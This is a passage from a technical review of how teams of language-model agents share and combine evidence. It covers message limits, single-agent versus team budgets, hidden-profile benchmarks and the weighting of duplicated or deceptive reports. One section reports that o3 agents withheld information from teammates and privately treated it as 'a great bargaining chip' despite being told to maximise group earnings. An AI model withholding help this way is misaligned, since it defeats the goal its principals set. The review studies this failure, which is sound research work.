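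Larrousse and colleagues apply the results to two radio transmitters that interfere with each other. Each sends at full power or not at all, and the team's payoff is the sum of the two data rates. In their example, each transmitter's link to its own receiver is strong half the time, while each interfering link is strong 90% of the time. If all the links are strong and full power is ten times the noise, one transmitter alone achieves 4.39 bits per channel use, but both together achieve a total of only 1.93. With their parameters, the average payoffs over all states at that power are as follows.

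| Policy | Average total data rate (bits per channel use) |
|---|---|
| Both always transmit | 1.33 |
| Agent 2 always transmits, agent 1 adapts | 2.79 |
| Both know the state and make the best joint choice | 3.55 |

One informed agent with a predictable partner thus gains about two-thirds of what full information would add, without sending messages. Larrousse and colleagues also find that, for payoffs of this kind, knowing future states may add little to this policy.

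### Long sequences and agreed codes

These rates are averages over long sequences. With a single fair bit, X can either send it, so that Y matches it every time, or send nothing, so that Y matches it half the time. To reach a 90% match rate without a longer code, X could send its bit in 80% of rounds and let Y guess in the rest, which uses an average of 0.8 bits per action.

Grouping the rounds into blocks of seven takes fewer bits. The Hamming code is a list of 16 seven-bit strings. Each of the 128 possible seven-bit strings is either on the list or differs in one place from exactly one listed string. For each block, agent X sends the position of the nearest listed string, which takes 4 bits, and Y copies that string. They match in 87.5% of rounds at 0.57 bits per action. Sending every fifth block in full raises the match rate to 90% and the message length to 0.66 bits per action. Getting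 close to 0.53 bits per action requires much longer blocks.

Such codes assume that X sees a whole block before it writes, that both agents know how often each action occurs, and that they have agreed on the code. A language-model agent repairing a new fault may act only once and have no agreed code. The lower limit on the message still applies, because Y's action can depend on X's only through what X sends, but a rate just above that limit may not be enough. A code that makes errors rare on average also cannot make two agents certain that a particular confirmation arrived.

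The main difficulty for language models is likely to be deciding what to say and interpreting it correctly. The number of bits they can send is often a lesser constraint, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can in principle convey almost 17 bits per token, and an agent in the running example has only one bit to report.

### The data processing inequality

Another limit does not depend on long sequences or codes. Let Y now stand for the correct answer to a question, C for everything in one agent's context, and M for a message that a program computes from C, perhaps with some unrelated randomness. The data processing inequality is

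I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

The proof expands I(Y; C, M) in two ways. This quantity equals I(Y; C), because M adds no information about Y once C is known, and it also equals I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M). The message M therefore loses exactly I(Y; C | M) of the information C contains about Y, and this loss is never negative.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to argue for single agents. An agent that holds C can generate M itself and apply any rule that a recipient of M could use to answer, with the same chance of error. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

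Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove that in any network without loops, and for any measure of loss, a central decision maker that reads all the other agents' outputs can do at least as well as a final agent that sees only something computed from them. The result also covers teams with dispersed information, but it compares the network with this central decision maker rather than with one ordinary member of the team.

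Neither version proves that messages make a team worse. In the running example, the three signals together provide 0.59 bits of information about the state, while a message that gives only the majority signal provides 0.52. An agent that follows this message is still right 89.6% of the time, the same as the full-information benchmark. A final agent that receives the original question and evidence along with its teammates' messages loses no information.

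The inequality also describes the best possible use of information, which a language model may not achieve. A model's reasoning is computed from its context, so by the same inequality it cannot add information about the answer either. Yet reasoning often improves the answer, because it makes information in the context easier to use. Messages between agents could help in the same way, but experiments are needed to show whether they do so more efficiently than one agent's reasoning.

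### Single agents and teams with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. The limit excluded prompts and final answers. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue, and each required several linked facts. Another language model graded the answers. The models tested were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

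The single agent could spend the whole budget on one attempt. The teams divided it in different ways:

- In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one worker after another solved them, and an aggregator wrote the answer.
- In the debate team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other's answers.
- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked in parallel.
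- In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy of four designs across the four models and two question sets. A fifth design, with parallel subtasks, never had the highest average and is not in the table.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
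| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models produced no useful reasoning, whether alone or in teams, so Tran and Kiela give those results little weight. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team by at least three percentage points. At 10,000 tokens, the debate, role-based and ensemble teams were all within one point of the single agent, so it is more accurate to say that it matched them than that it outperformed them. Only the sequential and subtask teams remained clearly behind.

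The single agent's lead over the sequential team is unlikely to be luck. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly as a single agent but not as a team, and 72 correctly as a team but not as a single agent. For Qwen3, the numbers were 96 and 60. If the two arrangements were equally good, splits this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

Debate had an advantage over the single agent in one combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. It scored higher at every limit from 500 tokens up, for instance 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000. Tran and Kiela count such results as ties when the confidence intervals overlap, but two results with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably.

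The single agent and the sequential team had equal limits on thinking tokens but used different amounts. When both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent averaged 286 visible thinking tokens on the questions that only it answered correctly, while the team averaged 565 on the same questions. Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's token counts are approximate, but the single agent's lead does not seem to come from thinking more.

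The errors are only limited evidence that the answer was lost in messages. Of the 124 questions that only Gemini's sequential team got wrong, there were 23 where the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. In the other 101, it never appeared in the team's reasoning. A worker may still have failed to pass on an intermediate fact, but the team also considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent and often drifted from the question.

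Tran and Kiela also compared several versions of Gemini on MuSiQue without a thinking limit. Accuracy rose for both the single agent and the sequential team from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. They did not repeat the full comparison of team designs in that test.

### When the argument for one agent fails

The argument assumes that one agent could hold all the evidence. When evidence is dispersed, a teammate's message can draw on evidence the listener lacks, and so add information. The team can then do better than any one member could alone, though the inequality still prevents it from exceeding the full-information benchmark.

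An agent can gain information without making better decisions. In the running example, an agent that sees only its own signal has 0.72 bits of uncertainty and is right 80% of the time. Hearing one teammate's signal cuts the uncertainty to 0.54 bits, but accuracy stays at 80%. If the two signals match, the agent names the state it would have named anyway, and if they differ, they cancel out. Hearing the second teammate's signal as well cuts the uncertainty to 0.41 bits and raises accuracy to 89.6%. An experiment that allowed only one message per agent could therefore find no benefit even though the message was informative.

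The argument also assumes that the single agent uses its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text given to Qwen3, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent did better when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, and the sequential team did better at 70%. But the single agent had a small lead when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

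Tran and Kiela explain the reversal by saying that messages drawn from the original context can preserve more information than a single agent's degraded view of it. In the experiment, however, both arrangements started from the damaged text, so an ideal single agent could still have done at least as well as the team. The result therefore suggests that dividing the work helped the model use the remaining information, rather than giving the team more of it.

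Finally, the inequality no longer applies once agents gather new observations. An agent that runs a query or tests a repair gets information that was not in the original context, as the model did in Heng's experiment when it could read the hidden event. A single agent could often run the same queries itself, so a team's advantage may come from running them in parallel or having access to different systems.

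### How message loss changes the best team size

Liu and colleagues model teams in which each agent votes on a yes-or-no question and other agents combine the votes. They measure performance by bias, which is twice the accuracy minus 1. A signal that is right 80% of the time has a bias of 0.6, and guessing has a bias of 0.

If a recipient misreads a vote with probability ε, the message multiplies its bias by a fidelity γ = 1 − 2ε. With a majority vote among three agents whose errors are independent, votes that arrive with bias u give the result a bias of

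f₃(u) = (3u − u³)/2.

With perfect messages, a vote among three agents raises a bias of 0.6 to 0.792, which corresponds to 89.6% accuracy. Larger teams can form a tree, in which groups of three vote, the results of three groups go to another vote, and so on. The next table shows the results for agents that are each right 80% of the time.

| Chance of misreading a vote | 3 agents | 9 agents, two layers | Limit with ever more layers |
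|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 10% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 72.5% | 50% |

At a 20% error rate, a vote among three agents is less accurate than one agent following its own signal, and every extra layer makes the result worse.

The dividing line depends on how one layer changes a weak signal. For groups of b agents, it multiplies a small bias by about

α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)f_b′(0)],

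where f_b′(0) is the slope of the majority function at zero and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Liu and colleagues prove that the result sinks to chance as layers are added if α ≤ 1, and settles at a fixed level above chance if α > 1. For groups of three with independent errors, the slope is 1.5, so the team must misread fewer than one vote in six. Shared errors make the requirement stricter. With ρ = 0.3 and a 10% chance of misreading each vote, three agents are right only 80.5% of the time, hardly better than one.

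A team also has to justify its cost. Suppose one agent's bias grows with its computing budget x as xᵝ, and a tree of N agents multiplies that bias by Nˢ, where s = log α / log b. If communication costs c tokens per agent, a total budget of B pays for N = B/(x + c) agents. Choosing x to maximise the final bias gives x = βc/(s − β), and therefore a best team size of

N\* = (B/c)(1 − β/s).

A team can outgrow a single agent with the same total budget only if s > β. Message loss lowers s and so reduces the best team size. Consider an example with B = 30,000 tokens, groups of three, messages of 100 tokens and β = 0.1. Each message is both written and read, and counting the higher layers gives c = 300. With independent errors, the best team size is about 73 agents if no votes are misread, 63 if 5% are misread, 40 at 10% and 7 at 12.5%. A single agent becomes better when the misread rate reaches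 just under 13%.

Longer messages may reduce errors, but they use more of the budget and more of the recipient's context window. If one agent with an 8,000-token window reads every 100-token message directly, it can combine at most 80 of them. Arranging the agents in a tree avoids this limit but passes information through more lossy steps. Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed group size, the best message length never has to decrease as the budget grows, while the team is far from its maximum accuracy. They also show that s cannot exceed ½ for majority votes, so if a single agent improves with budget at β = ½ or faster, adding voters cannot match that improvement.

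The formula for team size applies only when individual agents are slightly better than chance. Liu and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations with groups of five, γ = 0.6 and an initial bias of 0.05. Performance changed near the predicted correlation of about 0.24. Because the simulated agents followed the model's assumptions, this result supports the derivation but does not show that language-model teams behave this way.

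Votes also leave out much of what a useful message can contain. In the recommendation-service failure, an agent that saw only the trace could have voted for one of the five possible sources, but its vote would not have conveyed the more useful fact that the other four were still possible.

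## How teams of language models pool dispersed evidence

When agents vote, they share their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Voting fails in some tasks because each agent's own evidence favours a wrong answer and only the combined evidence favours the right one. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Li, Naito and Shirado credit the design to a 1985 study of human groups by Garold Stasser and William Titus.

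### A worked hidden profile

Suppose three agents have to choose between two repairs based on ten criteria. All three see the same four criteria, each of which favours the wrong repair by 3 points. The other six each favour the right repair by 3 points, and each agent privately sees two of them.

| Evidence an agent has | Points for the wrong repair | Points for the right repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
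| The shared four and its own two | 12 | 6 | Wrong repair ahead by 6 |
| The same, plus one teammate's two | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| All ten | 12 | 18 | Right repair ahead by 6 |

If the agents vote without talking, they all choose the same wrong answer. Adding more voters with the same mix of evidence would not help, because the agents all err for the same reason. A majority vote helped in the running example because the agents' errors there were independent.

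Discussion may not help much either. An agent has to learn at least three of the four private criteria it lacks before it changes its answer, and casual discussion tends to bring up criteria that every agent already has. If each of the three agents mentions one of its six criteria at random, a given shared criterion comes up with probability 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, compared with 17% for a given private criterion, which only one agent can mention.

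The agents could also exchange scores. Each reports that the wrong repair is 6 points ahead, and adding the reports gives it a lead of 18. But that total counts the shared criteria three times. Subtracting the two extra copies, worth 24 points together, puts the right repair ahead by 6, which is correct. One number from each agent is therefore enough here, but only if the agents know which evidence they share.

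### Divided evidence against complete evidence

Li and colleagues turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
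- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which villagers can still reach by road.

Li and colleagues designed three tasks and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote 200 more, of which 57 passed a filter. To pass, a task had to be one that GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. The agents in the main test did not know that their information differed.

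The main test covered 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, the newest being GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5. After discussion, an average of 30.1% of agents in teams with divided evidence chose the right option, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the evidence. Results varied widely between models, and GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of agents choosing correctly rose from about 22% before discussion to 67% after it, against 98% with full information, so discussion closed about three-fifths of the gap.

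People find these tasks hard too. On the three hand-designed tasks, the accuracy of 96 participants in groups of four rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for participants who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between pre-discussion and full-information accuracy for people, and a little under a third for GPT-4.1.

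Li and colleagues also varied the length of the discussion, again with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Accuracy was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. They suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop after 15 rounds is well within the error of such a small test. Accuracy stayed far below 73.3% even with more rounds of discussion.

They also report that failures worsen as teams grow. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. The effect of team size itself is uncertain because the decline is uneven, each size had its own tasks, and each size above four had only five. Larger teams also had to combine more private facts to reach the answer.

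*Silo-Bench* tests larger teams on computation, where there is no misleading shared evidence. Its 30 tasks fall into three groups of ten:

- In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others.
- In neighbour tasks, such as running totals, each agent depends mainly on the agents just before and after it.
- In global tasks, such as sorting, any part of the answer may depend on any agent's data.

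Teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files in 1,620 experiments with three open models from 2025. The average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

Larger teams held more data in total, so a fair comparison needs a single agent that holds as much data as the whole team. The next table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

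| Agents in the team | Aggregation, one agent with all data | Aggregation, team | Global, one agent with all data | Global, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The team did worse than the single agent at every data size. This held even as the data grew and the single agent struggled, which is when dividing the data is supposed to help.

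When 20 DeepSeek agents searched for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the efficient arrangement. For running totals, they wrote mostly to their neighbours. *Silo-Bench* concludes that the agents communicate competently but fail to combine the information they gather. However, a final score does not show whether the evidence reached the agent that gave the wrong answer, so this conclusion needs qualifying.

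### Messages that cannot carry the evidence

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) splits pooling into three requirements. The form of the message must preserve enough information (sufficiency), the sender must choose the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilization). Chu and Shen tested Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

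Sharing estimates may not be sufficient to pool agents' evidence, even when every agent is honest and accurate. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it saw. The agents therefore learn nothing from each other's estimates and need to share the connector types to determine whether they match.

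Chu and Shen measure this loss as

Δ = I(Y; U | S, P),

where Y is the answer, U all the private evidence, S the shared evidence and P the list of the agents' exact probabilities. In the connector example, the loss is 1 bit, the whole of the uncertainty.

The loss is zero if the private observations are independent given the answer and the shared evidence. The team's probability then follows from

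logit P(Y = 1 | S, U) = Σᵢ logit Pᵢ − (n − 1) logit P₀,

where Pᵢ is agent i's probability, P₀ the probability based on shared evidence alone, n the number of agents, and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). The last term removes the extra copies of the shared evidence, just as subtracting 24 points did in the worked item.

This condition held for three agents that each had one private sensor reading and shared an inspection report. Using the formula, both Qwen models recovered the correct joint probability in all 32 possible cases. The average prediction penalty was 0.63 bits, the lowest any method could achieve. Averaging the agents' probabilities raised it to 0.74 bits, and adding their logits without the correction raised it to 0.81.

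In a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, each of the three models got only 44 of 60 cases right with the formula. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications themselves, each model got all 60 right. The evacuation task has the same structure. The river level matters much more to someone who knows about the dam, so a leader's overall estimate may not convey what the others need.

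Proposed actions preserve even less than probabilities. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a small example. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the probability that action 1 is right be

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1.

1. Alice does not know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her. She reports 0.70.
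2. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, subtracts 0.15 because b₂ is −1, and reports 0.55.
3. Alice infers b₂ from Bob's number, subtracts another 0.10 and arrives at 0.45. Action 0 is now the better choice.

If they exchange only their preferred actions, Alice proposes action 1, Bob agrees because 0.55 is still above 0.5, and Alice learns nothing from his agreement. Across all possible values, this exchange leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time, judged against the choice of someone who sees all three. Two agents can therefore agree at every step without pooling their evidence.

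### Evidence that never arrives

A message format that can carry the evidence does not help if the sender leaves it out. Chu and Shen used a lookup task to test how agents select what to send. One agent holds a table of 16 or 64 error codes, each with a yes-or-no service decision, and another knows which code matters. If the table holder speaks first, it must send enough to answer any question, so the number of bits needed is proportional to the table's size. If the other agent names the code first, identifying one of 64 entries takes 6 bits and the answer takes 1.

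With delivered messages limited to 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases for both Qwen models. A fixed rule that sent as many table rows as would fit was right in 74. When the models chose the rows themselves, they were right in 66 and 69 cases, partly because they sent fewer rows than would fit. Asking first required three model calls instead of one, so Qwen3.5-27B used about 12,200 tokens per case, compared with 4,700 under the fixed rule. A compact code that fitted the whole table into 64 tokens did as well as asking first.

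In a hidden profile, an agent does not know what to ask for, and may not know there is anything to ask. Li and colleagues tried several changes to the discussion with teams of four GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Agents choosing the right option |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
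| Agents learn that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents takes a dissenting role | 49.2% |
| All facts go to everyone before discussion | 96.7% |

The last row shows that the agents used the facts once they were shared, so the main obstacle in these tasks was getting the facts into the discussion. The summaries could only repeat what an agent had already said. A single dissenter doubled accuracy, probably by delaying agreement, but with two dissenters accuracy fell back to 34.2%.

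Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to reason about what others may know but have not said. The set-up contributed to that failure. The prompt asked for messages of one or two sentences, which may explain why telling the agents to share everything worked much less well than forcing them to. Just telling the agents that their information differed closed more than a quarter of the remaining gap to the 73.3% that single agents reached with all the facts.

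Missing evidence also accounts for many failures in *Silo-Bench*. In 37.2% of about 300 analyzed runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough teammates. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 teammates. In 29.9% of runs, the agents settled on different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent received all the data but still calculated wrongly. These categories overlap, but only the last is clearly a failure to combine evidence.

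Sometimes an agent knows what a teammate needs and does not send it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested for this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with ten copies of one model that together held 100 pieces of information. A public directory listed who had what. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its copy. An agent's own earnings depended only on the tasks it completed, but the researchers told every agent to maximize the whole group's earnings.

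A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why models fall short, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests, leaving the agents to answer and submit, or the answers, leaving them to ask and submit. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, all from 2025, as shares of the program's score.

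| Model | Normal | Automatic answers | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95% when it did not have to rely on other copies of itself for answers. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it withheld information. The o3 agents' private notes support this, since 39% of them mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading.

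The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the normal runs, and automating the requests cut its score from 50% to 17%. Withholding alone cannot explain that drop, but the flood of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved. Yadav and colleagues also found no relation between a model's general ability and its score, though with only eight models they could easily have missed one.

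An agent that deliberately withholds information is failing to cooperate, but the hidden-profile agents that never mention a decisive fact may be fully cooperative and not realise that the others don't know it.

### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

Chu and Shen isolated the receiver's part by checking which facts had reached it. In one test, the message contained the question and an entire coded table of 1,024 entries. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when the limit was raised to 32,768 with the same prompts. The message already contained enough information, but the model needed more reasoning to extract it.

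A team's low final score can reflect failed communication rather than poor reasoning. Gemma-4-E4B got only 35 of 50 lookup questions right when its agents could ask first, but in 32 of the 50 exchanges the question never reached the agent holding the table. In the 16 cases where the final agent received both the question and the right table row, it answered correctly every time.

Natural language adds another difficulty, because the receiver must interpret words as the sender meant them. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each see a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents talk freely and must agree on every move. They score 1 for reaching the goal and less for stopping short.

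The design includes two solo tests, one with the complete map and one with both partial maps. About a third of the 32 models did worse with the two partial maps than with the complete one, so part of the difficulty is combining the information, even when one model has all of it. Nearly all models did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4, all from 2025.

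One pair of Grok-3 agents misunderstood each other's clear messages because the first gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mistake, since the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first accepted this even though its own map showed a path there. The theory of limited messages assumes an agreed code, which these agents lacked.

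The model that speaks first often sets the conventions for the conversation. In teams of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, the average score was 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 went first, it typically described its whole map with explicit coordinates and asked about the hidden cells. When it went second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style and plan one move at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.90 when Grok-3-mini opened, so its low score with itself did not mean it would work poorly with every partner.

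### Repairs and their measured gains

A pair of weak models can do better when a stronger model writes the first message. Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only that message, then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. For both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this closed much of the gap between a pair of weak models and a pair that included o3 throughout. When it wrote the message, o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the weak models had already talked.

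Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies for the failures in their test. The first was an explicit policy telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information it shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes, in case comparison was making the agents competitive. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of what the simple program achieved. The explicit policy raised o3's output by 83%, and hiding information raised it by 22%. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 99% with the policy, 75% with the bonus and 49% with the hidden information.

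Yadav and colleagues interpret explicit instructions as a remedy for incompetence and bonuses as a remedy for unwillingness. GPT-5-mini does not fit that division well, because it was highly competent when answers were automatic but gained more from instructions than from bonuses. The instructions also told agents to answer requests, so they may have addressed both problems. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared readily, changed little with either. Hiding the earnings more than doubled the output of GPT-4.1-mini, the lowest scorer of the eight models, but cut that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that good cooperators may rely on public signs of progress.

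Shi and colleagues tried to improve the messages agents send each other. In their version of the maze task, agents take turns suggesting the next move, either as a single action or as a probability for each direction. Probabilities are useful to a partner only if they are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. Models are often overconfident, and they may also shift towards the previous speaker's suggestion.

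To correct for both, Shi and colleagues trained a small network on 100 mazes. The network takes an agent's stated probabilities and the previous message, and returns probabilities that better match how often each move is right. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 other mazes, with 10 attempts each. An attempt counted as a success only if every move was correct.

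Raw probabilities worked no better than single actions for three of the four models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the success rate over four rounds for every model. The correction takes only the reported probabilities as input, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about a particular maze.

The mazes' layout explains part of this gain, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right. This rule did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds. The gain for GPT-5.4-nano is therefore mostly evidence that favoring down and right helps in these mazes. Only the trained correction's slight advantage for GPT-5 suggests that agents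 made better use of one another's uncertainty.

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agents solved almost no mazes even when they received their partner's full response, including its reasoning. But GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it had the complete map.

### Contrary evidence and newer models

Some teams pool evidence very well. Qwen3.5-27B delivered both the question and the right table row in all 100 lookup cases, and pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 in the mazes. In AsymPuzl, which splits small puzzles between two agents, GPT-5 and Claude 4 models reliably solved the puzzles in two turns. When a puzzle is that small, each agent can probably send everything it has, so it does not have to guess which fact matters. This may also explain why forced disclosure succeeded in HiddenBench.

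Some of these failures may not apply to newer models. The HiddenBench scores cover models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the finding that agents withhold help covers models up to GPT-5-mini, and the *Silo-Bench* results cover open models from 2025. The maze failure also occurred with the newer GPT-5.4-nano, although that test used a different protocol and a stricter measure of success. Chu and Shen also tested newer models, but these were small and exchanged highly structured messages, and their main failures came from tight message limits, omitted questions and too little room to reason.

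## How agents weigh conflicting and false reports

An agent that receives a teammate's evidence must still decide how much to believe it. When reports conflict, the right response depends on why they conflict.

- Independent errors: the agents made separate observations and some misread. The team should pool all the reports, and more observations will help.
- Copies: several reports repeat one observation. The team should count that observation once.
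- Outdated observations: the report was accurate when the agent looked, but the situation has changed. The team should give it less weight or look again.
- Faulty or deceptive agents: the report does not reflect what its sender saw. The team needs an outside check, or a decision rule that a few false reports cannot overturn.

### Three identical messages, four conclusions

In the running example, a signal is right with probability 0.8, so a report of "A" is four times as likely when the state is A as when it is B. By Bayes' rule, each independent report for A multiplies the odds of A by 4, and each report for B divides them by 4. The odds start even, so two reports for A and one for B give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, for A.

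The report for B is always a fresh, honest signal. If the two reports for A repeat a single signal, it and the signal for B cancel out, and the odds are even. The next table adds the other two causes.

| Source of the two reports for A | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent signals | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| One signal, reported twice | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Two independent signals, after which the state had a 25% chance of switching | 0.64 to 1 | 0.39 |
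| Two faulty agents that report A whatever they see | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |

An agent that receives only the conclusions "A, A, B" gets the same messages in all four cases, so it cannot tell which probability is right. A long record helps a little, because independent signals match in only 68% of rounds, while copies always match. But two nearly perfect independent sensors would also match almost always, so the agent has to know how accurate the signals are before it can infer from the matches whether they are copies.

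Agents therefore need to pass on each observation with its source, when it was made, and whether the sender made it or is relaying it. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), which tests how teams of language models recover facts from scattered evidence, also recommends separating first-hand evidence from repetition. These details are only as reliable as the agent that supplies them. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the conversation authenticates that source.

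### Partly shared sources

Many reports are only partly independent. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds an intermediate case in which two newspapers base their stories on the same wire report. Those two stories are better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two separate investigations.

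For normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the number of independent reports that k dependent ones are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If reports from the same source have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, three of them provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent reports, and no number of them provides more than 2 would. Counting all three in full therefore overstates the evidence, but treating them as a single report discards some of it.

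A similar ceiling applies when m agents read the same document. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), the variance of their average estimate is

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m,

where σ² comes from errors in the document, ν² from each agent's errors in reading it, and γ is the correlation between those reading errors. Adding agents shrinks only the last term. The paper adopted this version after one with independent reading errors failed to fit its data, and copies of one model are especially likely to misread a passage in the same way.

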